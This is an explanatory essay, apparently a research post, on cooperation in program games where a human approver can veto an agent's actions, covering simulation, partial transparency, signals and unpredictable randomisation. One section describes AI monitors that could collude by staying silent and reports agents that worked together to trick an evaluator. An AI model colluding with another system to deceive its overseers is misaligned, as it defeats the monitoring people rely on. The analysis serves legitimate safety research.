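Raising *e* shortens the chain, which makes the programs more tolerant of refusals. It also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because each side gets more cooperation whatever it does. If one side's final probability of cooperating is *p*, its payoff against a grounded program with an approver is 3(1 − *v*)[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p*. It cannot gain by cooperating less as long as (1 − *v*)(1 − *e*) is at least 1/3. When *v* is 0.03, this holds for *e* up to about 0.66.

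Below that limit, a side can gain by cooperating more. Without approvers this was impossible, because the programs already cooperated every time. With *e* = 0.1, a side can raise its payoff from 1.53 to 1.86 by switching to a program that always recommends cooperation, since it no longer copies the refusals in its simulations. The other side's best response would then be to refuse everything, so the result is not stable. The original pair is an exact equilibrium only where (1 − *v*)(1 − *e*) equals 1/3. At a veto rate of 3 per cent, this means setting *e* at about 0.66. Both sides then cooperate about 95 per cent of the time and get 1.91.

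Such a large *e* leads to losses against other kinds of opponent. If the other side always defects, the grounded program and its approver still cooperate 64 per cent of the time. FairBot also defects when the grounded program has an approver, because it can no longer prove that the other side will cooperate. Suppose A uses the grounded program with *e* = 0.5 and B uses FairBot. With no approver on either side, they would always cooperate. If only A has a manager, who refuses 3 per cent of recommendations, B finds no proof that A will cooperate and keeps its pallet, but A still releases its own 48.5 per cent of the time.

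### Leaving the approver out

The programs could keep refusals from accumulating by simulating only each other's recommendations. Both would then always recommend cooperation. With a veto rate of 3 per cent, each side would cooperate 97 per cent of the time after any vetoes, whatever the value of *e*, and would get 2 × 0.97 = 1.94.

But suppose A's manager secretly starts refusing everything. The simulations give the same results as before, because A's program has not changed. B still releases its pallet 97 per cent of the time, so A gets 3 × 0.97 = 2.91 instead of 1.94, and B gets -0.97. B's approver has the same incentive to refuse, so neither side has a reason to carry out what both programs recommend.

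Including the approvers in the simulation prevents this only if the simulated approver behaves like the real one. A program could simulate A's manager with a random number that produces a refusal 3 per cent of the time. If the real manager began refusing everything, the simulated manager would still refuse only 3 per cent of the time, and B would again release its pallet to a firm that kept its own.

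The program could instead put each simulated request to the real manager. This would be a nuisance for the manager, who would have to answer several hypothetical requests for every real one. It would also work only if the manager could not tell the two kinds apart. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulated programs of their kind cannot tell that they are in a simulation, but a manager who knows that a request is hypothetical can sign it without consequence and refuse the real one.

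### Interpreting

Language models have recently made it possible to read a program more loosely, much as a lawyer reads a contract. In a 2013 tournament, programs received one another's source code, but analysing it was so hard that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*).

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand such code. A model read each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

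The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its score fell only to 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step, with Mistral Small going from 40 to 80 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

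The models were significantly less accurate on programs that act partly at random. For a reader who knows nothing about the approver, a veto adds the same kind of uncertainty to a program that is otherwise easy to predict. But a reader who understands the code of a program that defects one time in twenty can find that figure in it, while A's code does not show how often its manager will veto.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs against each other. Pairs of agents based on Kimi K2 played ten matches of ten rounds each. Before every match after the first, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and write a new program. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

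The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the main users of feints, code that seemed designed to mislead the opponent. But they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take hold. In a second game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both.

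The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they had a record of play. Relying on the record would help a counterpart that faces an approver, because the code omits the manager but the record of which pallets left A's warehouse reflects every refusal. A single exchange has no such record.

In the related idea of *policy-conditioned policies*, an agent's strategy depends directly on the strategy of the agent it faces. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that agents cannot do this by reading each other's neural networks, because a network may have millions of parameters and two networks that behave alike can have entirely different ones. They therefore had o4-mini write each agent's strategy as ordinary code. The model read the other agent's code, wrote a response, and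 revised it after seeing error messages and payoffs.

In three simple coordination games, the agents reached the best outcome almost at once. They did worse at a harder task that required two agents to collect food together on a grid. Some attempts came close to the best score, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later stages. In all these games the agents had the same interests, so neither could gain by misleading the other. The results are evidence that a language model can respond sensibly to code, but they don't test whether it can detect a partner that intends to defect.

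Glass used plain English instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, decides whether to share a sum of money equally or take it all, and the other has no say. Each player's strategy is a short document. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's strategy. One strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Others always share, always take, or base the decision on how the other player treats third parties.

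Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 pairings of nine strategies. Two other models did the same and agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them. The disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether one strategy counted as cooperative by another's standards. Mirror scored highest. For each unconditional strategy, there was a conditional one that did at least as well against every opponent.

When Mirror meets itself, both sharing and taking would be consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem resolves a similar question for two FairBots in favour of cooperation. Here the outcome depends on the language model, which chose sharing because it interpreted Mirror as a cooperative strategy. As Glass notes, this is a disposition of the model, not a property of the strategy. A model with a different disposition could read the same words and choose taking.

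Interpretation also makes legibility a matter of degree. Paraphrasing a strategy would defeat the identical-code program but hardly matters to a language model, though the model may misread an honest strategy. In Glass's game, a strategy gains about five times as much when another shares with it as it gives up by sharing, so it loses much more when others misread it than when it wrongly shares. With the pallets, the ratio is three to one. An honest firm therefore has good reason to describe itself plainly.

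### What a reader can learn from an approval policy

A could publish a written policy for its manager alongside its program, such as "The manager signs every one-for-one swap if the part numbers are correct and the other firm's release is binding." B's agent cannot prove anything about the manager from this sentence, but a language model can learn a lot from it.

The model can work out which facts the manager is supposed to check and whether the proposed swap passes. It can also spot where the policy gives the manager discretion. A manager who "must sign unless the parts are faulty" has much less room to refuse than one who "may sign if satisfied with the terms". If A also provides records of past decisions, the model can look for cases in which the manager departed from the policy and use them to estimate the veto rate.

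Another system that reads A's policy cannot tell from the policy alone whether A's manager will follow it today. The manager can read the policy, agree with all of it, and still decline to sign. This gap does not exist in Glass's game, where the language model that reads a strategy also carries it out. Glass assumes that every strategy can be read with certainty and warns that misrepresented strategies would change the results. A could also write a misleading policy, just as the deceptive agents wrote misleading code.

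Agreement among several language models would not remove this problem. If three models all predict from the same policy that the manager will sign, B can be fairly confident that it has understood the policy, but none of those predictions is based on observing the manager.

### Known and hidden veto rates

B does not need certainty that the manager will sign. Suppose B has no approver, and A's program recommends release only if B releases its pallet. If B keeps its pallet, it gets 0. If it releases, it gets

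3(1 − *v*) − 1.

B's average payoff is above 0 as long as the veto rate *v* is below 2/3. B gets 1.91 on average at a veto rate of 3 per cent, and 0.5 at 50 per cent. The same limit applies to the grounded programs, because they need (1 − *v*)(1 − *e*) to be at least 1/3, which is impossible for any positive *e* once *v* reaches 2/3. A fixed and known veto rate below 2/3 is therefore tolerable, even if nobody can predict the manager's next decision.

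Whether the rate stays fixed matters much more. While B releases its pallet, A's payoff is 3 − (1 − *v*) = 2 + *v*, so A gains from every additional refusal. If B can see the rate, A has a reason to keep it low enough that B will still deal. If A can raise the rate unseen, it can make what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation, a change in what one side will do that alters nothing the other side can observe. B's program can't respond to a change it can't detect, so A does best to raise the rate to 1. B can foresee this, so it keeps its pallet even if A's manager has signed every release so far.

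## How much of the system must be readable for cooperation to hold

B cannot trust a manager whose veto rate A could secretly raise. In practice, though, B will usually know something about the manager. It may have a reference from another customer, or know that both firms recruit their managers in the same way. Duclaux and colleagues modeled such partial knowledge, and their model helps to work out how good B's information has to be.

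### Beliefs in place of code

In an ordinary program game, each program receives the other side's code. In the partial-transparency model, it instead receives a belief about that code, which is a list of programs the other side might have submitted, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines the belief that the other side receives about each program.

At one extreme, the belief always gives probability 1 to the right program, and the model is the ordinary program game. At the other extreme, every program produces the same belief, so the other side can't respond to the choice of program, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Most real cases lie in between. One AI system may be able to question another without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, or it may know only that both systems come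 from the same company.

### Changes that leave no trace

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, the player must have a substitute program that takes that action when it receives that belief and produces the same belief on the other side as the original did.

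Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that neither player chooses at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

1. Take any pair of programs in equilibrium. Suppose that A's program takes action *a* and B's takes action *b*.
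2. Let *x* be the action that gives A the highest payoff against *b*. A has a substitute program that looks the same to B and takes action *x* on the belief that A's program receives.
3. If A submits the substitute, B's program receives the same belief as before and still takes action *b*. Because B's program has not changed, A's program also receives the same belief as before, so it takes action *x*.
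4. A now gets the most it can get against *b*. But the original pair was an equilibrium, so the switch cannot have raised A's payoff. Action *a* was therefore already a best reply to *b*.
5. The same argument applies to B, so *a* and *b* are best replies to each other. That makes them a Nash equilibrium.

The converse is easier to show, because for any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, each side can submit a program that ignores its input and always takes its equilibrium action.

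The model has no approvers, so applying the proof to A's manager is an inference, not a result that Duclaux and colleagues state. The proof still works for a manager who can only block releases, even though the theorem's definition requires that a player can switch to any action. It uses only the switch to a best reply in step 2, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect, which the manager can do by blocking a release. A hidden veto, which the manager could start using without changing what B observes, is therefore enough for the proof to apply.

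A hidden veto on one side is also enough to prevent cooperation. If only A has one, steps 1 to 4 show that A keeps its pallet in every pure equilibrium. B would then get -1 by releasing its own pallet, but it can guarantee itself at least 0 by submitting a program that keeps the pallet. So B keeps its pallet too, even though B has no manager and everything about B is readable.

Choosing at random does not help, because any remaining chance that A will cooperate is one that A could profitably remove without B noticing.

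Tests do not necessarily solve the problem. Duclaux and colleagues note that if one side sees only the other's responses to a set of test inputs, the other side can deviate on any other input. Testing A's manager with sample requests would have the same weakness if the manager could recognise them.

### A signal about the manager

Now suppose A's owner appoints an approver who either honours every deal or refuses every deal. B can't see which, but it receives a signal that is right with probability *q*, perhaps a reference from a former customer or a record of past approvals. B's program releases its pallet if the signal indicates that the approver honours deals. A's program recommends release only if B's program follows this rule.

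If A appoints the honouring approver, A always gives up its pallet and receives B's with probability *q*, so its payoff is 3*q* − 1. If A appoints the refusing approver, it receives B's pallet only when the signal is wrong and gives up nothing, so it gets 3(1 − *q*). Honouring pays when

3*q* − 1 ≥ 3(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be at least 2/3.

| Accuracy of the signal | A's payoff if the approver honours | A's payoff if the approver refuses |
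|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 66.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

So cooperation can hold even if B is wrong about the manager up to a third of the time. The original game has the same condition: cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the other side's probability of cooperating by at least a third. Here, appointing the honouring approver raises that probability from 1 − *q* to *q*, and the difference reaches a third when *q* is 2/3.

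The two kinds of error need not be equally common. If B releases its pallet to 40 per cent of honouring approvers and to no refusing ones, honouring still yields more than refusing, 0.2 against 0. It also yields more if B releases its pallet to every honouring approver and to 60 per cent of refusing ones, 2 against 1.8. B can therefore be very suspicious or very gullible and still support the deal, as long as it releases its pallet to honouring approvers sufficiently more often than to refusing ones.

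The errors hurt A. When the signal wrongly indicates that the approver will refuse, B keeps its pallet and still receives A's. If the signal is accurate 2/3 of the time, an honouring A gets 1 on average while B gets 2.33. The firm with the unreadable manager therefore has a good reason to pay for better evidence about that manager.

### Eight programs and a cut-off

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation depends on transparency when there are more than two possible programs, using a library of eight and the same payoffs as the pallet swap. Two of the programs each take a fixed action. Four simulate the opponent against simple test programs and respond to what it does. TitForTatBot, for example, does whatever the opponent would do to a program that always cooperates. The other two search for proofs. One of them, DupocBot, defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate.

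With full transparency, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In another equilibrium, each side picks its program at random and both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each side uses DupocBot at least one time in nine. The researchers then simulated 1,000 populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Each population started with a random mix of programs, and all of them ended up cooperating fully.

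Under partial transparency, each program has a caution level. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if its belief puts at least 80 per cent probability on opponents it would cooperate with. These beliefs come from two kinds of signal. Programs are hard to tell apart from behavioural signals if they act alike against the eight library programs, and from syntactic signals if their code is alike.

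The researchers measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
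|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the threshold, but no population ended there. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling and cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

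More cautious programs need more transparency before they cooperate, and programs that must be certain their counterpart will cooperate need full transparency. Those programs will never cooperate with a system that has a human veto, because no one can be certain what a person will do.

The exact thresholds are a poor guide to real systems because they were calculated for a fixed library of eight short programs, and nobody could write a new program in response to the signals. Even with full transparency, adding two programs that each betray one particular opponent reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation from 100 to 97.5 per cent. A few outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the researchers' assumption about it in the main results is wrong, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but each caution level no longer has a single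 threshold.

### Which part B can read

A single figure for transparency can also be misleading, because it does not specify which facts the signal reveals. Suppose A has one of the eight programs and either an honouring or a refusing manager. There are then 16 possible joint systems, and identifying one takes four bits. If B can read the program perfectly but learns nothing about the manager, it has three of the four bits, a transparency of 0.75. In the experiments, 0.48 was enough at a caution of 0.8, but here 0.75 is not enough at any caution, because the missing bit is whether the manager will veto the deal. With a longer program, transparency could be arbitrarily close to 1 and the two firms would still keep their pallets.

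Conversely, a single bit of information about the other player's strategy can be enough if it is the right bit. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) studies players who see only which of a few classes the other's strategy belongs to. In one example with two classes, strategies in the first cooperate with anyone in the first class, and strategies in the second defect against them. If both players cooperate with the first class and defect against the second, they do well together and neither can gain by switching. Neither can identify the other's exact strategy, but each has what Wärneryd says is needed, "information about what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator".

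B therefore needs to know only whether A's manager will sign once B has committed to releasing its pallet, not who the manager is, how they think or what other deals they would accept.

Wärneryd also shows that complete legibility is impossible if players may use any rule at all. Suppose a set contained every rule for responding to the other player's rule. A new rule could respond to each rule in the set by doing the opposite of what that rule does against itself. The new rule would differ from each rule in the set in how it responds to that rule, so the set did not contain every rule. Program games avoid this contradiction by allowing only rules that a computer program can carry out.

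### A single number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues let each agent see only one number, which measures, with some random error, how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. Each agent cooperates if the number is no higher than its own threshold.

In the main example, the payoffs are those of the pallet swap with 1 added to each. The number each agent sees is the gap between the two thresholds plus an error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one agent then lowers its threshold by a small amount *d*, its probability of cooperating falls by 2*d*, because its threshold is lower and the number it sees is higher. The other agent's probability falls by only *d*. The first agent gains 2*d* by cooperating less but loses 3*d*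 because the other agent also cooperates less, so it ends up worse off by *d*.

As in the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a signal that never varies leaves only the equilibria of the original game. But with a suitable measure of difference, a number that can only be 0 or 1 can sustain every outcome that full transparency can. Similarity also has an advantage over full transparency, which allows many unequal outcomes. If the measure of difference meets some natural conditions, the best equilibrium of a game like the pallet swap is unique and gives both sides the same payoff.

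Learning to cooperate this way was harder. Two randomly initialised agents trained against each other generally ended up defecting. The agents reached partly cooperative equilibria only after a first round of training in which each learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents.

A measure that compares only programs has the same weakness as the identical-code test, because changing the manager does not change its result. To support the swap, the measure would have to compare how the joint systems decide.

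### Noise and the follower who stops looking

A signal that is almost always right can still fail if the side that receives it has no reason to act on it. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) concluded that when a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it, even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

To see why, suppose in the pallet example that B chooses its response only after seeing the signal. Suppose also that A's agent keeps A's pallet whenever B keeps its own, so both firms get 0 if B does not deal.

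If A is sure to appoint an honouring approver, B knows that an unfavourable signal must be a mistake and releases its pallet anyway. But then A does better to appoint a refusing approver, whether the signal is right 90 per cent of the time or 99.9 per cent. So A cannot be certain to appoint an honouring approver in any equilibrium.

The outcome resembles the one with undetectable deviations, where A's deviation leaves the signal unchanged. Here, the deviation almost always changes the signal, but B ignores it.

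Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the pallet example, with a signal that is 90 per cent accurate, A appoints an honouring approver 9 times in 11. B therefore has enough doubt to take an unfavourable signal seriously, and releases its pallet only 60 per cent of the time after seeing one. On average, A gets 1.92 and B gets 1.45. If the signal is 99 per cent accurate, A appoints an honouring approver about 98 per cent of the time.

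Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that when observation is slightly noisy, games with more players also typically keep at least one of the outcomes they have under perfect observation, but not always all of them.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested which equilibrium economics students in Berlin reached. A leader chose one of two actions, and a follower saw the choice either perfectly or with 1 or 10 per cent noise. Committing earned the leader 4.80 German marks if the follower went along with it, compared with 3.20 if both played as though nothing were observable. Each condition had 20 leaders, who met a new follower in each of five rounds.

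The number of leaders who committed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last with 1 per cent noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10 per cent noise. The first round at the higher noise level looked like Bagwell's prediction, but with experience the players moved towards the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens had defended. The game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a follower who believed in the commitment did best by going along with it, but the results suggest that people keep using a good signal even when they could rationally ignore it.

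Programs can avoid the problem. If B submits a program that always acts on the signal about A's manager, B cannot change its mind when the signal is unfavourable. A's program can check B's program and recommend release only if it always acts on the signal. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy, A then always appoints an honouring approver and both firms get 1.8. This is slightly worse for A than the mixed equilibrium but considerably better for B.

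The cost of checking raises a similar difficulty. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader's action has even a small cost, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if nobody could observe it. If B is sure that A's approver honours deals, B will not pay for a reference, and if B does not check, A has no reason to appoint such an approver. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational. It might also do so if B's program had to buy the reference and A's program could verify this requirement.

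### Contracts that the other side cannot see

Paying A's manager for every completed swap may not reassure B if the payment is secret. In economists' models of such delegation, the results depend heavily on whether the other side can see the contract. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone knows the contracts, any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another can become the only equilibrium.

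Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that contracts nobody else can observe do not work as commitments under standard conditions. As Koçkesen and Ok (2002) put the result in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without delegation. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a secret bonus for signing would not persuade B to release its pallet. B would reason that A could just as easily have offered a secret bonus for refusing.

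Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that a hidden delegate can still bring an advantage, depending on the type of delegation, whether the game may repeat and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. Koçkesen and Ok explain how hiring a delegate can itself be informative. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who plays for themselves will accept $1. Suppose instead that the responder pays an agent to play for them, under a contract that the proposer cannot see. The proposer may reason that nobody would pay an agent just to accept $1, conclude that the agent has orders to refuse it, and offer $5.

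This inference can help a player seem tough, but not trustworthy. If B learns that A has gone to the trouble of appointing an approver, B may think A wants somebody to catch mistakes, or somebody who will receive B's pallet and then refuse to sign. The second arrangement would give A 3 instead of 2, so B has no reason to find the appointment reassuring.

### People who give themselves away

People reveal their intentions even though they have no source code. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, called players translucent if they believe the other side might notice a change of plan and respond to it. Their opening example involves two firms that can cooperate or sue each other. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board before acting, and the decision might leak. If a firm believes that a leaked decision to sue would cause the other to sue too, it may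 prefer to cooperate.

Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued brings a large penalty *p*. Cooperation is rational if the probability of a leak, multiplied by *p*, is greater than *r*. In the pallet swap, *p* is 3 and *r* is 1, so the probability of a leak must be more than a third. The leak in this example comes from the people whose approval each firm needs, so they make cooperation possible.

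*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) added doubt about whether the other player would have cooperated in the first place. Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and will notice a plan to defect with probability α and defect in return. Planning to defect then lowers the other's probability of cooperating from β to (1 − α)β, a fall of αβ. Cooperating is rational if αβ*b* is at least *c*, where *b* is the benefit of receiving cooperation and *c* is the cost of giving it.

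In the pallet example, αβ must be at least a third. This product is how sure A's manager is that B would otherwise release its pallet, multiplied by the chance of detection. If the manager is 90 per cent sure, the chance of detection must be at least 37 per cent, and this rises to 67 per cent if the manager is 50 per cent sure.

The leak has to reach B before B acts. If the manager decides only after B's pallet has left, there is no decision to leak in time. But a manager who already intends to refuse may well reveal it when talking to B's staff while the firms are arranging the swap.

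It can also be enough that the manager *believes* they are readable. The condition in Capraro and Halpern's result concerns only the player's beliefs, not what the other side would actually notice. They use it to explain why people often cooperate with strangers in anonymous experiments, where nobody can see their faces. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others do notice. The theory fits the finding that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes more common as its benefit rises and its cost falls, although other theories could explain that too. If it is right, some managers will sign because they believe B can read them, even if B can't. B would benefit without knowing which managers believe this.

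### When the cooperation is collusion

The pallet firms are worse off when cooperation fails, but Duclaux and colleagues had in mind a case where people are better off if it fails. Some methods of keeping AI systems safe have one system check or challenge another and report what it finds. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither reported, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating then means staying silent, so if both systems cooperate, they collude against the people who rely on them.

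The researchers cite reports of a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, although this seemed against their individual interests.

On this reading, the thresholds mark how much the systems may safely learn about each other, and some are very low. At a caution of 0.5, a syntactic signal that removed 7 per cent of the uncertainty was enough for full cooperation. Designers who want to prevent collusion by keeping such agents ignorant of each other would have to hide nearly everything about them.

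A human overseer who can veto one agent's silence could also break the agreement, even if the agents can read each other's code completely. With these payoffs, the other agent will tolerate any fixed, known veto rate below two thirds, so the overseer would have to veto more often than that or leave the agents unable to rule out a higher rate.

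## Trusting a system whose behaviour can be predicted only as odds

In the pallet swap, B can tolerate any fixed, known veto rate below two thirds. But if A sets the rate, it will choose one just under that limit, which leaves B with almost no expected gain. If B also had to pay to find out the rate, it would do better not to swap.

A simpler game, in which only one side has to trust the other, makes it easier to see when this problem destroys trust.

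### Learning the action or only the odds

Suppose one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before deciding what to do. Only that player simulates, whereas the grounded programs simulate each other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) assumes that the simulation reveals the other player's exact action, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the simulation reveals only the probability of each action, because an AI system may use a source of randomness that nobody else can predict.

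If a robot playing rock-paper-scissors picks each move a third of the time, an opponent who can predict its exact move always wins, while one who can predict only the odds gains no advantage. If the robot's owner instead picks at random from three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, either kind of prediction reveals the move, because the random choice is made before the opponent looks at the robot.

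If no manager at A has to approve its actions, B can predict exactly what A will do by running A's program. Once a manager can veto those actions, B can still run the program, but it can only estimate the odds of a veto, even from a long record of the manager's decisions.

### A loan to a robot

Kovařík and Hammond's team use the example of an investor deciding whether to lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for its owner. If the robot cooperates, the investor and owner split a $40,000 profit, but if it defects, the owner keeps the loan. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the investor's first.

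| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the owner never does worse by submitting a robot that defects, so the investor walks out and both get 0.

Now suppose the investor can pay 2 to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do. She would not keep simulating if the owner always submitted a cooperative robot, because once she was sure it would cooperate, she would save the 2 and trust it without checking. The owner would then do better with a robot that defects.

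Instead, the investor and the owner both randomise. Simulating costs the investor 2 and saves her 100 whenever the robot would have defected, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when 2 per cent of robots defect. The owner earns 20 from a cooperative robot whether or not she simulates it, and 100 from a defecting one only if she trusts it blindly, so he is indifferent when she trusts blindly 20 per cent of the time and simulates the other 80 per cent. On average, the investor gets 0.98 × 20 − 2 = 17.6 and the owner gets 20. Walking out is still an equilibrium, but both prefer this one.

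If the cost of simulation falls to 1, the investor still simulates 80 per cent of the time, because that figure depends only on the owner's payoffs, but the share of robots that defect falls to 1 per cent. The 2023 paper proves that equilibria follow this pattern in general, except at a finite number of costs where they can change abruptly.

It also proves that simulation helps whenever it uses few enough resources and lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. The theorem covers games in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action, subject to a technical condition on ties. The simulated player must also be the one that later acts, and it must not behave differently because it has noticed the simulation.

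### How the owner can lower the odds

If simulation reveals only the odds, trust disappears. Suppose the robot cooperates with probability *p*. Trusting it is then worth

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100

to the investor. This is above 0 if *p* is more than 100/120, or about 83 per cent.

A robot that always cooperates earns its owner 20. If he replaces it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, the investor will still trust it, and the owner will get 20.8. He can keep lowering the rate to 83 per cent, which earns him 33.3.

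He can go below 85 per cent, the rate at which the investor's expected gain of 2 just covers the cost of simulating. By the time she knows the rate, she has already paid, and walking out will not get her money back. She therefore trusts any robot that cooperates at least 83 per cent of the time. At exactly that rate her expected gain is 0, so she loses the 2 she paid to simulate.

The investor can foresee this, so she does not simulate. Without simulation, the owner's best robot always defects, so the investor walks out. This is the only equilibrium, and the owner gets 0 instead of the 20 he could have had under exact prediction.

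*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes committing to a probability distribution as even more advantageous than committing to a single course of action. That advantage depends on the other side seeing the commitment. Here the investor has to pay to see it, and she has no reason to pay when the owner is free to choose the odds.

The argument assumes that the investor always makes the best choice once she knows the odds. She could instead submit a program that always simulates the robot and walks out if it cooperates less than 95 per cent of the time. The owner's best response is a robot that cooperates exactly 95 per cent of the time, which earns him 24 and leaves her with 14 − 2 = 12. This works only if she cannot override the program, because trusting a 90 per cent robot would be worth 8 to her and walking out is worth nothing. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer left such threats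 out of their model and acknowledged that this limits how widely their results apply.

The owner may also be more careful if the investor can only roughly estimate the odds. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that a rate that is ideal when the other side knows it exactly can be far from ideal when the other side sees only a limited number of past choices. Suppose the investor's program trusts the robot if at least 84 of 100 past decisions were cooperative. A robot that cooperates 83 per cent of the time fails this test about half the time, which halves the owner's payoff to roughly 16. At 90 per cent, it passes about 98 per cent of the time and earns him about 27. The investor then gets nearly 8, more than enough to cover a cost of 2. As before, this works only if her program keeps to its rule.

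### Trusting the robot only partly

Trust can also survive if the investor has a safer way to deal with the robot. In the 2024 paper's example, she can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. Both players then get 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses only 25 and the owner gains 25.

This partial trust is worth 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 25 to her. She prefers full trust only if

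120*p* − 100 ≥ 35*p* − 25,

which means that *p* must be at least 75/85, or about 88 per cent.

The owner now has a reason not to go below 88 per cent, because at that rate the investor still trusts his robot fully and he gets 29.4. If he goes any lower, she switches to partial trust and he gets at most 14.3. At 88 per cent her expected gain is 5.9, which she can put towards the cost of the simulation.

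In equilibrium, with a simulation cost of 2, the owner submits the 88 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 per cent. The investor simulates 31 per cent of the time, fully trusting the 88 per cent robot and walking out on the defector. When she doesn't simulate, she gives partial trust. The share of defectors is 8 per cent because simulating saves her 25 whenever she meets one, and 8 per cent of 25 is 2, the cost of simulating.

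| The investor can learn | Investor's payoff | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The exact action | 17.6 | 20 |
| Only the odds | 0 | 0 |
| Only the odds, but can trust partly | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Both players gain as long as simulation costs less than about 4.8. The investor gains much less than she would from exact prediction. However, exact prediction can do harm by exposing secrets such as a password.

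Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation helps in a class of games with several levels of trust. In these games, the simulated player can only cooperate or defect, and always gains by betraying trust. Greater trust increases both players' payoffs if the simulated player cooperates, and increases the simulator's loss if it defects. The theorem also requires that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly, and that the owner gains enough from cooperating under full trust.

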